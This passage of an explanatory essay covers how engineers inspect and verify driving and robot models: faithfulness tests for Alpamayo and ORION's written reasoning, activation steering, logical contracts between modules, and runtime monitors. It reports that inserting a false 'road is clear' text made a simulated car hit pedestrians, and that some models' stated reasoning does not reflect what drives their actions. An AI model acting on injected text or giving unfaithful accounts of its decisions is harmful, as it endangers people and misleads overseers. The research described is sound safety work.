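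To find out whether the plan depends on an intermediate result, an engineer has to change that result and see whether the plan changes. In a network like UniAD, an engineer could delete the query that represents a pedestrian and see whether the car still slows down. Waymo's posts and *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* don't report such a test.

The driverless car company Motional and MIT used CW-Net to explain a learned planner's decisions through named concepts. They ran it on a real car, with a safety operator, on a test track and on public roads around Las Vegas. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) reports that CW-Net could not detect the concept "bike", which suggested that the training data had too few cyclists or that one of the training settings didn't work. The company calls the explanations causally faithful, whereas plain-language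 explanations may be inaccurate.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) shows why such a claim needs measuring. It estimates how much of a network's effect on its output passes through the named concepts. On a standard set of bird photographs, the figure was 91.3% for the paper's own design and 41.6% for a common earlier design, although both identified the concepts about equally well. Most of the earlier network's effect therefore bypassed the concepts it displayed. Although this result comes from bird photographs rather than traffic, a correct list of objects on a car's screen could be misleading in the same way.

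### Reasoning written before the action

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models write a sentence before they plan a path, along the lines of "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version, whose developers used both people and software to label reasoning for training, and also tested the model on a vehicle. With $x$ for the images and other inputs, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the path, such a model works in two steps:

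$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

The path can depend on the text, but the second step also takes $x$ as input. A network could therefore learn to plan from the images alone, and its sentence would still look like a sensible explanation.

Song and colleagues found one sign of this when they trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background text. The models could still plan well without the reasoning or even the images, but planned worse without the background text. Song and colleagues suggested that the reasoning was a by-product of planning, not a cause. But comparing differently trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the text it has just written. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the text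 of four trained models and letting them plan again from the same images.

A network may react to any change of wording, so the team also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. They subtracted the paraphrase's effect from that of each edit:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the original path and the new one. For scale, the path's movement was also measured with the cameras blanked. The first two models in the table were tested on recorded scenes from one dataset, and the two Alpamayo models were tested on scenes from another.

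| Model | Deleting the text | Rewriting the decision in it | Blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

For ORION, replacing the decision with a different one had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Removing the text, or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, affected ORION and AutoVLA more than most changes to its meaning did. Changes in meaning did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but even the largest effect was about a fifth of that of blanking the cameras. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it, which suggests that the text normally adds little to what the network already gets from the images.

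Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ORION by a different method in *VLADriveBench*. They ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. At low speeds, ORION's planned action matched its text 96.5% of the time when the text called for acceleration and 85.7% of the time when it called for slowing down. This comparison alone would suggest that the explanations were reliable.

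The team then inserted a text that ORION had once written before braking. On an empty road, this text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in 3 seconds at 82% of time steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.85 metres. The text affects ORION's driving, but not because of what it means. Text and action usually agree because both depend on the same images.

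In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, a sentence about a nonexistent stopped car shortened the planned path, and a sentence telling the model to accelerate lengthened it. When the model's text included the nonexistent car throughout a simulation, the vehicle had covered 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have.

Nguyen and colleagues call the effect of Alpamayo's reasoning on its driving strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the two weakly coupled. Their measurements conflict less than these descriptions do. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper limit, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and probably relied more on the text when the simulator's images were unfamiliar. Blanking every camera is also a harsh comparison for text edits, since an edit could reverse a decision and still move the path much less. Both teams found that Alpamayo-1.5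 responds to meaning more consistently than R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit its extra reinforcement learning, but version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

A text that influences the path may still describe it badly. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. For R1, the figure was 59 of 121. AutoVLA's paths ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, even though rewriting its decisions had little effect. The measure may understate how well Alpamayo's text matches its path, because its sentences often announce small nudges, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. But the study's examples include paths that stayed about the same after the announced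 direction had changed.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase objects that the model's text had given as reasons. In the scenes where the editing left no visible traces, the new text never mentioned the missing object. However, the path did not always follow the new text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) proposes a related test, in which a model has to separate objects that affect the car's behaviour from conspicuous ones that don't, and then adjust its planned path when the scene changes.

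A closer connection between text and action makes the driving more vulnerable to errors in the text. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Even with the inserted text, it stopped for a car blocking the lane. Errors in ORION's text affect its driving less, but the text is useless as an explanation.

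A monitor could catch some of these errors before the robot acts. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes one that reads the beginning of the reasoning and predicts whether it will turn out to be correct. If it predicts an error, the monitor steers the model towards different reasoning. It needs the images as well as the text, because the text alone doesn't show whether a statement such as "the road is clear" is true.

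Developers can also train models to give better explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision. Their additional training raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two existing methods, while driving performance remained competitive.

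Written reasoning also takes time. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can write out its reasoning when a situation requires it, but that doing so for every decision would be too slow. Most decisions would then have no text from before the action, and any answer the network gives afterwards is a new output that needs its own tests. Robot developers have another reason to drop the text, because a model can do intermediate steps in its activations instead of in words. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several such models from 2026.

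### Changing a robot's activations

If the readable outputs are incidental, an inspector can examine the network's activations instead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of robot models that correspond to ideas such as "slow" and "up", then turned them on to see whether the robot moved accordingly.

Their method uses the feedforward layers, which occur throughout these networks. Each such layer adds up fixed lists of numbers $w_i$, weighted by activations $f_i$ that depend on the input $x$:

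$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

If the network were producing text, each $w_i$ would make some words more likely and others less likely. The researchers put each $w_i$ that most favours words such as "slow" and "slowly" into a "slow" group. They then set the activations $f_i$ for that group to a fixed value $\alpha$ and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Engineers make these robot models by retraining vision-language models to produce actions, and it wasn't obvious that the word meanings would survive. In the model the team sampled, recognisable patterns were about as common after retraining as before.

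The team steered the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA in ten simulated household manipulation tasks. Turning on the "fast" group instead of the "slow" group made the gripper move 28% further on average. Standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the effect was almost zero or slightly reversed.

The team also used a physical UR5 robot arm with the 3-billion-parameter model π0-FAST. The arm had to put a toy penguin in a basket, with ten attempts for each condition. Turning on the "low" group produced the lowest movements and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. The "high" group made little difference compared with the unsteered model. In a second task, with a toy seal, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, while the computer calculated what the steered versions would have done. The "slow" group gave the slowest calculated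 movements, and "fast" again did little. The physical evidence for steering therefore covers only the height of movements.

This is direct evidence that the "low" group can affect the arm's movement. It doesn't show that the model uses the group to lift a penguin when no one intervenes. Häon and colleagues point out that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same numbers can mean different things in different models and tasks. Steering a robot towards caution could therefore make it stop working.

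Studies from 2026 try to locate faults as well as change behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes to check whether vision-language-action models had connected the instruction to the scene. The probes could read this information more than 99% of the time, so the paper places the fault later, in the part of the network that produces actions. An engineer might therefore retrain that part and leave the cameras alone. The diagnosis is plausible but indirect, because a probe can read information in a form that the rest of the network can't use.

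*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces the instruction into the action-producing parts of two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by copying activations between runs with differently worded instructions. It also describes a warning from Grant and colleagues, who examined five models and found that averaging activations over all input positions destroyed information the robot needed to act. The averaged version still seemed to reconstruct the original well, so checking reconstruction quality alone would miss the loss.

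Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking activations down into many separate features. Häon and colleagues avoided them because they need a lot of training data and robot data is scarce, but *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies them to robot models.

### Two camps, similar networks

Waymo says it has tried purely end-to-end driving and rejected it. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told the news site Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that such systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Neither the article nor Waymo's accompanying post gives figures to support this. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has years of test data that newer rivals lack.

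Waymo has the better public safety record, but that record isn't evidence for the older modular design. The company has rejected the many small models of its early years, which it calls "modular spaghetti", and now trains a few large parts together. Its research head, Dragomir Anguelov, said on a podcast that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not whether it has modules. Understanding AI concludes that the modular and end-to-end camps both exaggerate their differences. The British company Wayve presents its network as a single model, but its own diagram also shows a "safety expert sub-system".

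Tesla expects one simple architecture with enough data to outperform a design that people have divided into modules, and says the same approach works across vehicles, places and even humanoid robots. This may be right, but public crash and mileage data don't yet allow a fair comparison of the two designs. Waymo's cars also have laser scanners and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras, so even a clear difference in crash rates wouldn't show which architecture was better.

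For investigators, the differences are easier to state. Suppose a robot swerves in an empty aisle:

| Design | What the recording can contain | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, as in the rover | Every message between modules | Which message was wrong, and what the planner does with a corrected one |
| Jointly trained parts with readable objects, as at Waymo | Objects and predicted paths, plus embeddings | Whether the robot detected something that wasn't there, but not whether the plan relied on it |
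| One network with outputs on request, as at Tesla | Sensor data and control actions | Whether the network reports an obstacle when prompted later, and which changes to the images stop the swerve |
| Written reasoning, as in Alpamayo | Sensor data, text and path | Whether the text mentions an obstacle, and how far editing it changes the path |

An investigator can learn much about the behaviour of a robot with separate modules by reading a log. If one network replaces the modules, the investigator has to rerun it with something changed to find the cause of a behaviour, and usually only the maker has the data and weights to do that.

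Elluswamy showed how such reruns can help with repairs. Tesla took a year-old recording in which a car passed too close to a pedestrian and simulated how a newer network would drive through it. The new version moved aside much earlier. The result is good evidence that the company has fixed that case, but it doesn't show what the old network got wrong, so engineers can't tell from it which other situations the repair covers.

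## Do checks on separate modules add up to knowledge of the whole robot?

When a robot has separate modules, engineers can prove properties of one, test another and read the code of a third. But even if every module passes its own check, the rover can still come too close to a drum in the waste store. Before engineers can draw conclusions about the whole rover, they have to write down what each module requires from the others and confirm that the others provide it.

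### Contracts

Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, do this with contracts in first-order logic, a standard notation for statements about "every" and "some". Each contract pairs an assumption about a module's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, extend the method and adapt it to ROS. In their notation, a module $C$ has the contract

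$$\forall\, \bar i_C, \bar o_C \cdot \mathcal{A}_C(\bar i_C) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_C(\bar o_C)$$

Here $\bar i_C$ and $\bar o_C$ are lists of the module's inputs and outputs, and the diamond means "eventually". If the inputs satisfy the assumption $\mathcal{A}_C$, the module will eventually produce outputs that satisfy the guarantee $\mathcal{G}_C$. If the inputs don't satisfy it, the contract allows any output.

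Suppose module 1 sends its output to module 2. An engineer can chain their contracts with this rule, in which the line at the bottom follows from everything above it:

$$\begin{array}{c}
\mathcal{A}_1(\bar i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_1(\bar o_1) \qquad \mathcal{A}_2(\bar i_2) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_2(\bar o_2) \\
\bar o_1 = \bar i_2 \qquad \mathcal{G}_1(\bar o_1) \Rightarrow \mathcal{A}_2(\bar i_2) \\
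\hline
\mathcal{A}_1(\bar i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_2(\bar o_2)
\end{array}$$

The key condition is $\mathcal{G}_1 \Rightarrow \mathcal{A}_2$, which means module 2 must be able to handle any output that module 1's guarantee allows. Similar rules apply when one module feeds several others or several modules feed one.

In the 2020 paper's example, a rover has a detection module, a planner and an agent, which all use a map divided into squares. Detection guarantees that it reports any obstacle on a square, the planner guarantees that its routes are free of obstacles, and the agent guarantees that it chooses the shortest route. Applying the rule twice shows that if detection receives valid input, the agent will eventually choose the shortest obstacle-free route.

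The team formally verified the planner and the agent, but left detection to testing because it may contain a learned component. The detection module's contract uses the expression $obstacle(x,y)$ for whatever is really on a square. This avoids defining an obstacle in terms of pixels, but leaves that problem to whoever tests the module. The reasoning is logically valid, but it depends on a guarantee about detection that nobody can prove.

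The rule doesn't depend on how anyone checked a contract, so engineers can choose a method to suit each module. In an earlier project that Luckcuck and colleagues describe, a model checker couldn't verify a rover's planner on grids larger than 4 by 4 squares. The team switched to a proof method that covered grids of any size, but it required a more abstract version of the planner. Engineers can also replace a module. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second decision-making agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It meets the same contract as the original, so conclusions that rest only on that contract still hold.

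### Five centimetres too many

Suppose the waste-store rover must stay at least 0.30 metres from every drum. The planner keeps its routes 0.40 metres away to allow for error in the rover's estimated position. The planner's contract guarantees the 0.30 metres, assuming the error is at most 0.10 metres. (For simplicity, the controller follows the route exactly.) The localisation module guarantees an error of at most 0.08 metres in clear air and 0.15 metres in dust.

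One day the store is dusty and the estimate is off by 0.14 metres. The rover passes 0.26 metres from a drum. Localisation has met its contract, which allows errors under 0.15 metres, and so has the planner, whose contract doesn't cover errors above 0.10 metres. Testing either module against its own contract would reveal nothing wrong, and neither would testing the whole rover in clear air.

The chaining rule exposes the problem at once. With $e$ for the position error, it requires

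$$e \le 0.15 \;\Rightarrow\; e \le 0.10$$

which is false for $e = 0.12$, for example. An engineer can discover this by comparing one line from each contract, without seeing the code or internal state of either module. The two modules could come from different companies that keep everything else secret.

The engineer may be able to fix the problem from outside, by making the planner keep 0.45 metres away. But if the rover is 0.45 metres wide and the gap between two rows of drums is 1.30 metres, the new margin creates another problem. With the old margin of 0.40 metres, the rover needs $0.40 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.25$ metres and fits through, but with the new one it needs 1.35 metres and doesn't fit.

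In that case localisation has to become more accurate in dust, so the engineer needs to know why dust makes it worse. The laser beams may be reflecting off dust in the air, so the module detects walls that aren't there. The wheels may be slipping on a dusty floor, so the module overestimates how far the rover has travelled. Or the module may be discarding so many suspicious laser readings that it relies almost entirely on the wheels.

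All three faults could produce the same position messages. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to see which readings the module accepted, how much weight it gave each sensor and how it spread probability over possible positions. The faults also need different remedies. Discarding more laser readings would help with the false walls, but would make things worse if the module was already discarding too many.

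### A case study with four modules

Luckcuck and colleagues tried their method on a simulated rover called Jackal, which has to take radiation readings at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They started from the ROS graph, merged related nodes and left out others, and ended up with four modules:

| Module | Guarantee, in simplified form | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It gives one estimated position | Reading the code |
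| Navigation | It reports arrival when the estimated position matches the target | 47 drives in simulation |
| Agent | It inspects each waypoint it reaches, then goes on to the next, or to the exit if radiation is high or no waypoints are left | Model checking |
| Radiation sensor | It classifies readings below 120 as green, from 120 to below 250 as orange, and the rest as red | Proof by hand |

The localisation guarantee is very weak because it requires a single position, but not a correct one. A module that always placed the rover at the entrance would satisfy it. Contracts like these could not have exposed the mismatch in the dust, because neither the localisation contract nor the navigation contract limits the position error. The team chose to read the code partly because the simulated sensors had no noise, so experiments would have shown little.

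For navigation, the rover drove to random points, and the team compared its final position with the target. The average distance was 21.4 centimetres, within their tolerance of 25 centimetres, so they concluded that the module met its contract. But the contract is meant to hold for every drive, and the worst one ended 43 centimetres from the target. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which can't be right. The best drive ended 8 centimetres from the target, and these two results alone would put the standard deviation at 3.7 centimetres or more.

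To check the agent, the team had to translate the contract into the model checker's language. The contract requires the agent to inspect waypoint $i$ when it gets there, but the agent's "inspect" action doesn't name a waypoint. In the direct translation, a rover that skipped waypoint 4 would still have passed as soon as it inspected waypoint 5, so a proof could have been correct without showing that the agent met the contract. The team noticed this and added a version that refers to the agent's beliefs about what it has inspected.

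The team derived from the combined contracts that if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading isn't negative, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold. This modest result illustrates a drawback of working upwards from the modules. In the earlier rover project, engineers started with the requirement that the rover must never run out of battery and showed that the modules' contracts implied it. When Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to the same rover, they could derive only that it recharges fully when required.

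To see how widely the approach applies, they reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that it would work for the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 dealt with swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules can't handle. Four dealt with systems that weren't modular, and ten were borderline, mostly small teams of independent robots. These counts leave two papers unaccounted for. An end-to-end driving network would presumably count as non-modular, since it has no internal interfaces to which engineers could attach contracts.

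### Checking contracts while the robot runs

A module can break its contract in service even if it passed every check beforehand. Engineers can add runtime monitors, separate programs that check whether a module's behaviour satisfies a stated property. Luckcuck and colleagues built a tool called VANDA that automatically generates monitors from the guarantees in a contract. Each monitor is a ROS node that subscribes to the relevant topics and publishes a warning if it detects a violation.

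Monitoring is much easier than model checking, because a monitor examines only the run taking place. In the case study, the team timed the rover's tour with and without monitors, averaging over 30 runs, and found a negligible difference. However, a monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, and it can't rule out violations in situations the robot hasn't encountered.

Monitors can check only the data they receive. The agent in the case study originally did not publish some information, such as its belief about which waypoint it had reached, so the team had to modify it to publish this information to a topic. A guarantee about position error is even harder to check. A simulator provides the rover's true position, but in a real store the monitor has only the estimate being checked. Engineers could put markers at surveyed points on the floor and compare the estimate with the true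 position whenever the rover passes one. Between markers, they could monitor the spread of the localisation module's probability distribution, which would also require publishing internal state.

VANDA's monitors also don't check assumptions. For most modules this is reasonable because, by the chaining rule, the assumption follows from another module's guarantee, which has its own monitor. But no module guarantees that the air is free of dust. If localisation guaranteed an error of 0.10 metres on the assumption that there was no dust, a monitor could detect that the guarantee had failed, but not whether the software or the dust was the cause. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding monitors for assumptions about the environment.

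### Catching space debris

A robot arm for removing debris from orbit provides a more physical test of these ideas. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) worked out the requirements for software that already existed. The arm has to grip the engine nozzle of a dead satellite or spent rocket stage and pull the object closer. A camera produces a cloud of 3D points, one software module filters them, another chooses the best place to grip, and a controller moves the arm.

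The team wrote 20 requirements. Two apply to the whole system. It must grip the target at the chosen point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. The rest are more specific. For example, the camera must be at least half a metre from the target, the target must be motionless before contact, and the gripper must apply a force of 180 newtons. The team then wrote each one in FRET, a NASA tool that gives a restricted form of English an exact logical meaning.

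Some requirements changed meaning when they were formalised. One calls for the software to generate "several candidate grasping points", but its formal version only requires the number of candidates to be zero or more, which is true of any list. Another sets a minimum distance of 1 centimetre from the edge of the nozzle, but its formal version requires exactly 1 centimetre.

Dafny proofs covered five of the 20 requirements, all concerning the filter and the choice of grip. They apply to a Dafny model of the original Python program, with simplified versions of the library functions that the program calls. One requirement is that the filter must never pass on an empty point cloud. Part of the filter removes every point beyond a certain depth, so that only the nozzle remains. If this would remove all the points, the model returns the original cloud instead. The proof succeeds, but the next module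 then receives a cloud that is valid under the contract yet contains only points that the filter should have removed, none of them on the nozzle it has to grip.

For another subset of the checks, the team generated runtime monitors from the requirements and tested them by deliberately introducing faults. The monitors detected such faults, according to the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, which includes the project as a case study. The report also describes experiments on a physical testbed, where hardware limits posed problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

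Both results are useful, though the engineers had anticipated the faults. The hardware result matters more to whether separate checks add up. A simulated gripper can apply exactly 180 newtons because a programmer set that value, whereas a real gripper's force depends on its motor, its sensors and the surface it touches. A contract that holds for the simulated module may be false for the physical one, and then engineers can no longer rely on any conclusion they derived from it.

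### What the contracts leave out

The Jackal rover is supposed to inspect all 12 waypoints eventually, unless high radiation forces it to give up. Suppose a pallet blocks the way to waypoint 5. Navigation reports that the move has failed, and the agent only logs the failure, so the rover stays where it is and never completes its tour. Yet no module has broken its contract, because the agent's duties begin when it reaches a waypoint, and navigation guarantees only that it will report an arrival correctly. The requirement depends on the rover being able to reach every waypoint, an assumption that appears in none of the four contracts.

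A contract can also differ from what people asked for. The case study's requirements describe only a red reading as high, but under its contract the agent also abandons the tour at orange. This may be sensible caution, but an orange reading at waypoint 5 would leave the remaining waypoints uninspected, and checking the agent against its contract would never reveal this departure from the requirements.

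The guarantees include almost no timing. "The rover will eventually stop" is true even if the rover stops only after hitting a drum. A monitor also cannot catch a violation of such a statement, because however long the rover has been moving, it might still stop later. VANDA's monitors avoid this problem by leaving out "eventually" and checking the guarantee against the messages. Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to replace "eventually" with deadlines later in development. The deadlines of modules in a chain then add up. If perception may take 0.1 seconds, the agent 0.1 and the planner 0.2, a rover moving at 0.3 metres per second may travel 0.12 metres before it has a new route.

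Delay can break a contract even in clear air, when localisation guarantees an error of at most 0.08 metres, which is within the planner's limit. If the planner uses a position that is 0.2 seconds old and doesn't correct for movement, the rover may have moved 0.06 metres since then, so the total error can reach 0.14 metres. The rule for modules that receive several inputs has a similar weakness, because it assumes that each input remains available, and by implication valid, until the others arrive.

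Feedback between modules causes a subtler problem, because the chaining rules assume that contracts don't depend on one another in a circle. Such circles arise naturally in robots. Suppose localisation guarantees an error of at most 0.10 metres if the rover drives no faster than 0.3 metres per second, and the planner guarantees that the rover stays within that speed if the error is at most 0.10 metres. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that the rover is slow and accurate. It could drive at 0.5 metres per second with an error of 0.2 metres without breaking either contract, because both assumptions would be false.

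Engineers can repair the argument by adding time steps. With $e_t$ for the error and $v_t$ for the speed at step $t$, the contracts become

$$v_t \le 0.3 \Rightarrow e_{t+1} \le 0.10, \qquad e_t \le 0.10 \Rightarrow v_{t+1} \le 0.3$$

If the rover starts out slow and accurate, it stays that way at every later step. But if someone bumps into it and the error at step 5 jumps to 0.2 metres, the planner may choose too high a speed at step 6, which allows another large error at step 7. The contracts allow the disturbance to pass back and forth between the two modules indefinitely. An investigator who examined either module alone would find that it had always kept to its contract.

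Luckcuck and colleagues offer a rule for loops, assuming that each module finishes its work and produces a correct result every time. The general case requires finding an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop, which they leave for future work. They also apply all their rules by hand, which would be laborious for a robot with dozens of modules.

### A proof, a test result and a score

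Once each module has had a suitable check, somebody has to combine the results into one safety argument. Suppose the rover's planner has a proof, localisation has test results and perception gives scores. These are different kinds of result. The proof establishes what the planner does if certain conditions hold, the tests give an upper limit on how often localisation fails, and a score of 0.95 for a drum applies to one object in one image.

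An engineer can combine some of this by asking how the rover could come too close to a drum despite the proof. Either the position error was too large, or the drum was missing from the map, or the proof doesn't apply to the program that was running. The probability of the accident is therefore at most the sum of three others:

$$P(\text{too close}) \le P(e > 0.10) + P(\text{drum missed}) + P(\text{proof does not apply})$$

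This holds even if the causes are related, for instance if dust affects both the lasers and the camera. Suppose the rover has made 300 test visits to waypoints without an excessive position error, and 1,000 without missing a drum. By the $3/n$ rule, the first term is at most 1% and the second at most 0.3%, each with 95% confidence. The total is at most 1.3%, with at least 90% confidence that both limits are right. The tests must cover the conditions the rover will meet, so 300 visits in clear air would be weak evidence of how it performs in dust.

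The planner's proof neither adds to the 1.3% nor lowers it. More work on the planner would be wasted, but 3,000 clean visits for localisation would bring the total down to 0.4%. Farrell and colleagues similarly observe in their workshop report that a robot's overall reliability depends heavily on its least reliable component.

Only tests with known drums can supply the second term, the chance of missing a drum, because the dangerous drums are the ones to which the network gives a low score or none. A score of 0.95 applies to a drum the network has found, so it does not imply a 5% chance of missing one.

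Nobody has a good figure for the third term. It includes the chance that the engineers proved the wrong property, like the one that allowed a skipped waypoint, or that the model used in the proof differs from the real code. Leaving the term out is the same as setting it to zero. Cardoso and colleagues note that proofs usually concern a simplified version of a system, while tests can run the actual code. They conclude that confidence should rise when engineers apply several methods to the same module. In their example, the planner and the agent are suited to testing, simulation and formal methods, but detection is suited only to testing. Counting methods is a reasonable first guide, though three methods that share the same mistaken assumption would justify little more confidence than one.

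Different methods help most when researchers can use the results of each to correct the others. The workshop report describes a robot that hands a person a table leg, but must first check the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure. The team combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with the physical robot, and used the output of one method to improve the models or requirements of another.

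The workshop's participants consider it an open question how to turn such results into a single number or a single defensible argument. They also ask how engineers can be sure that methods applied to different modules check the same property. They propose, among other things, writing contracts with deadlines and probabilities, such as an error of at most 0.10 metres in 99% of cases within a tenth of a second. Engineers could then add up the failure probabilities directly, as in the sum above, but someone would still have to show that the 99% figure is correct.

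### Explaining a decision that involves several modules

The same difficulty arises after an accident. Winikoff argues in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that research on explainable AI concentrates on single components, such as a classifier or a decision-making module, when people need explanations of whole systems. In his fictional example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The reply is that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks why no other manoeuvre was possible and eventually learns that the image-processing module hadn't recognised the pedestrian as human, because the packages she was carrying partly hid her.

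Explaining the decision-making module alone would have traced its decision no further than the car behind. Explaining the image classifier alone might have shown why it missed the pedestrian, but not why that led to a collision.

Winikoff proposes giving each module its own explainer and event data recorder, since a planner and an image classifier need different kinds of explanation. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes them to the right explainer and leaves out of the answers what the user already knows. Each answer must consist of parts that the user can question separately. If one module relied on another, the answer must also refer to that other module so that the interface can route the next question. Answers may also need to include a level of confidence and the situations in which they apply.

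Suppose the rover's operator asks why it passed 0.26 metres from a drum. The agent's explainer can answer only that the rover was on its way to waypoint C. The planner's explainer can add that, based on the position the planner had received, the route stayed 0.40 metres from the drum, and can refer the operator to localisation. There, the operator can learn that the position was uncertain because localisation had rejected most of its laser readings.

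Even this chain of answers omits the most important fact, that the planner could tolerate an error of only 0.10 metres while localisation was allowed 0.15. That fact isn't part of either module's internal state, so neither recorder would contain it. The explainers would need access to the contracts as well as the recordings.

Winikoff presents an architecture and a list of research questions rather than a finished system. One question is how the interface finds the right module. If each module has its own set of actions, a fixed list is enough, or the robot can label every action with the module that chose it. But some decisions involve several modules in turn. In another of Winikoff's examples, the sensing module detects an obstacle but decides against stopping because of a car behind, the rule-based module decides against changing lanes, and the planner chooses to slow down and hit the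 obstacle as the least bad option. Labelling that action "planner" would be correct but would leave out the decisions made by the other two modules.

Questions about what the robot didn't do are harder, because an action that never happened has no label. To answer "why didn't you stop?", the explainers need either a record of the alternatives each module evaluated, or a way to explore them in trial runs. The rover's explainer would do this with the agent alone, but a decision to stop can also depend on perception and the planner.
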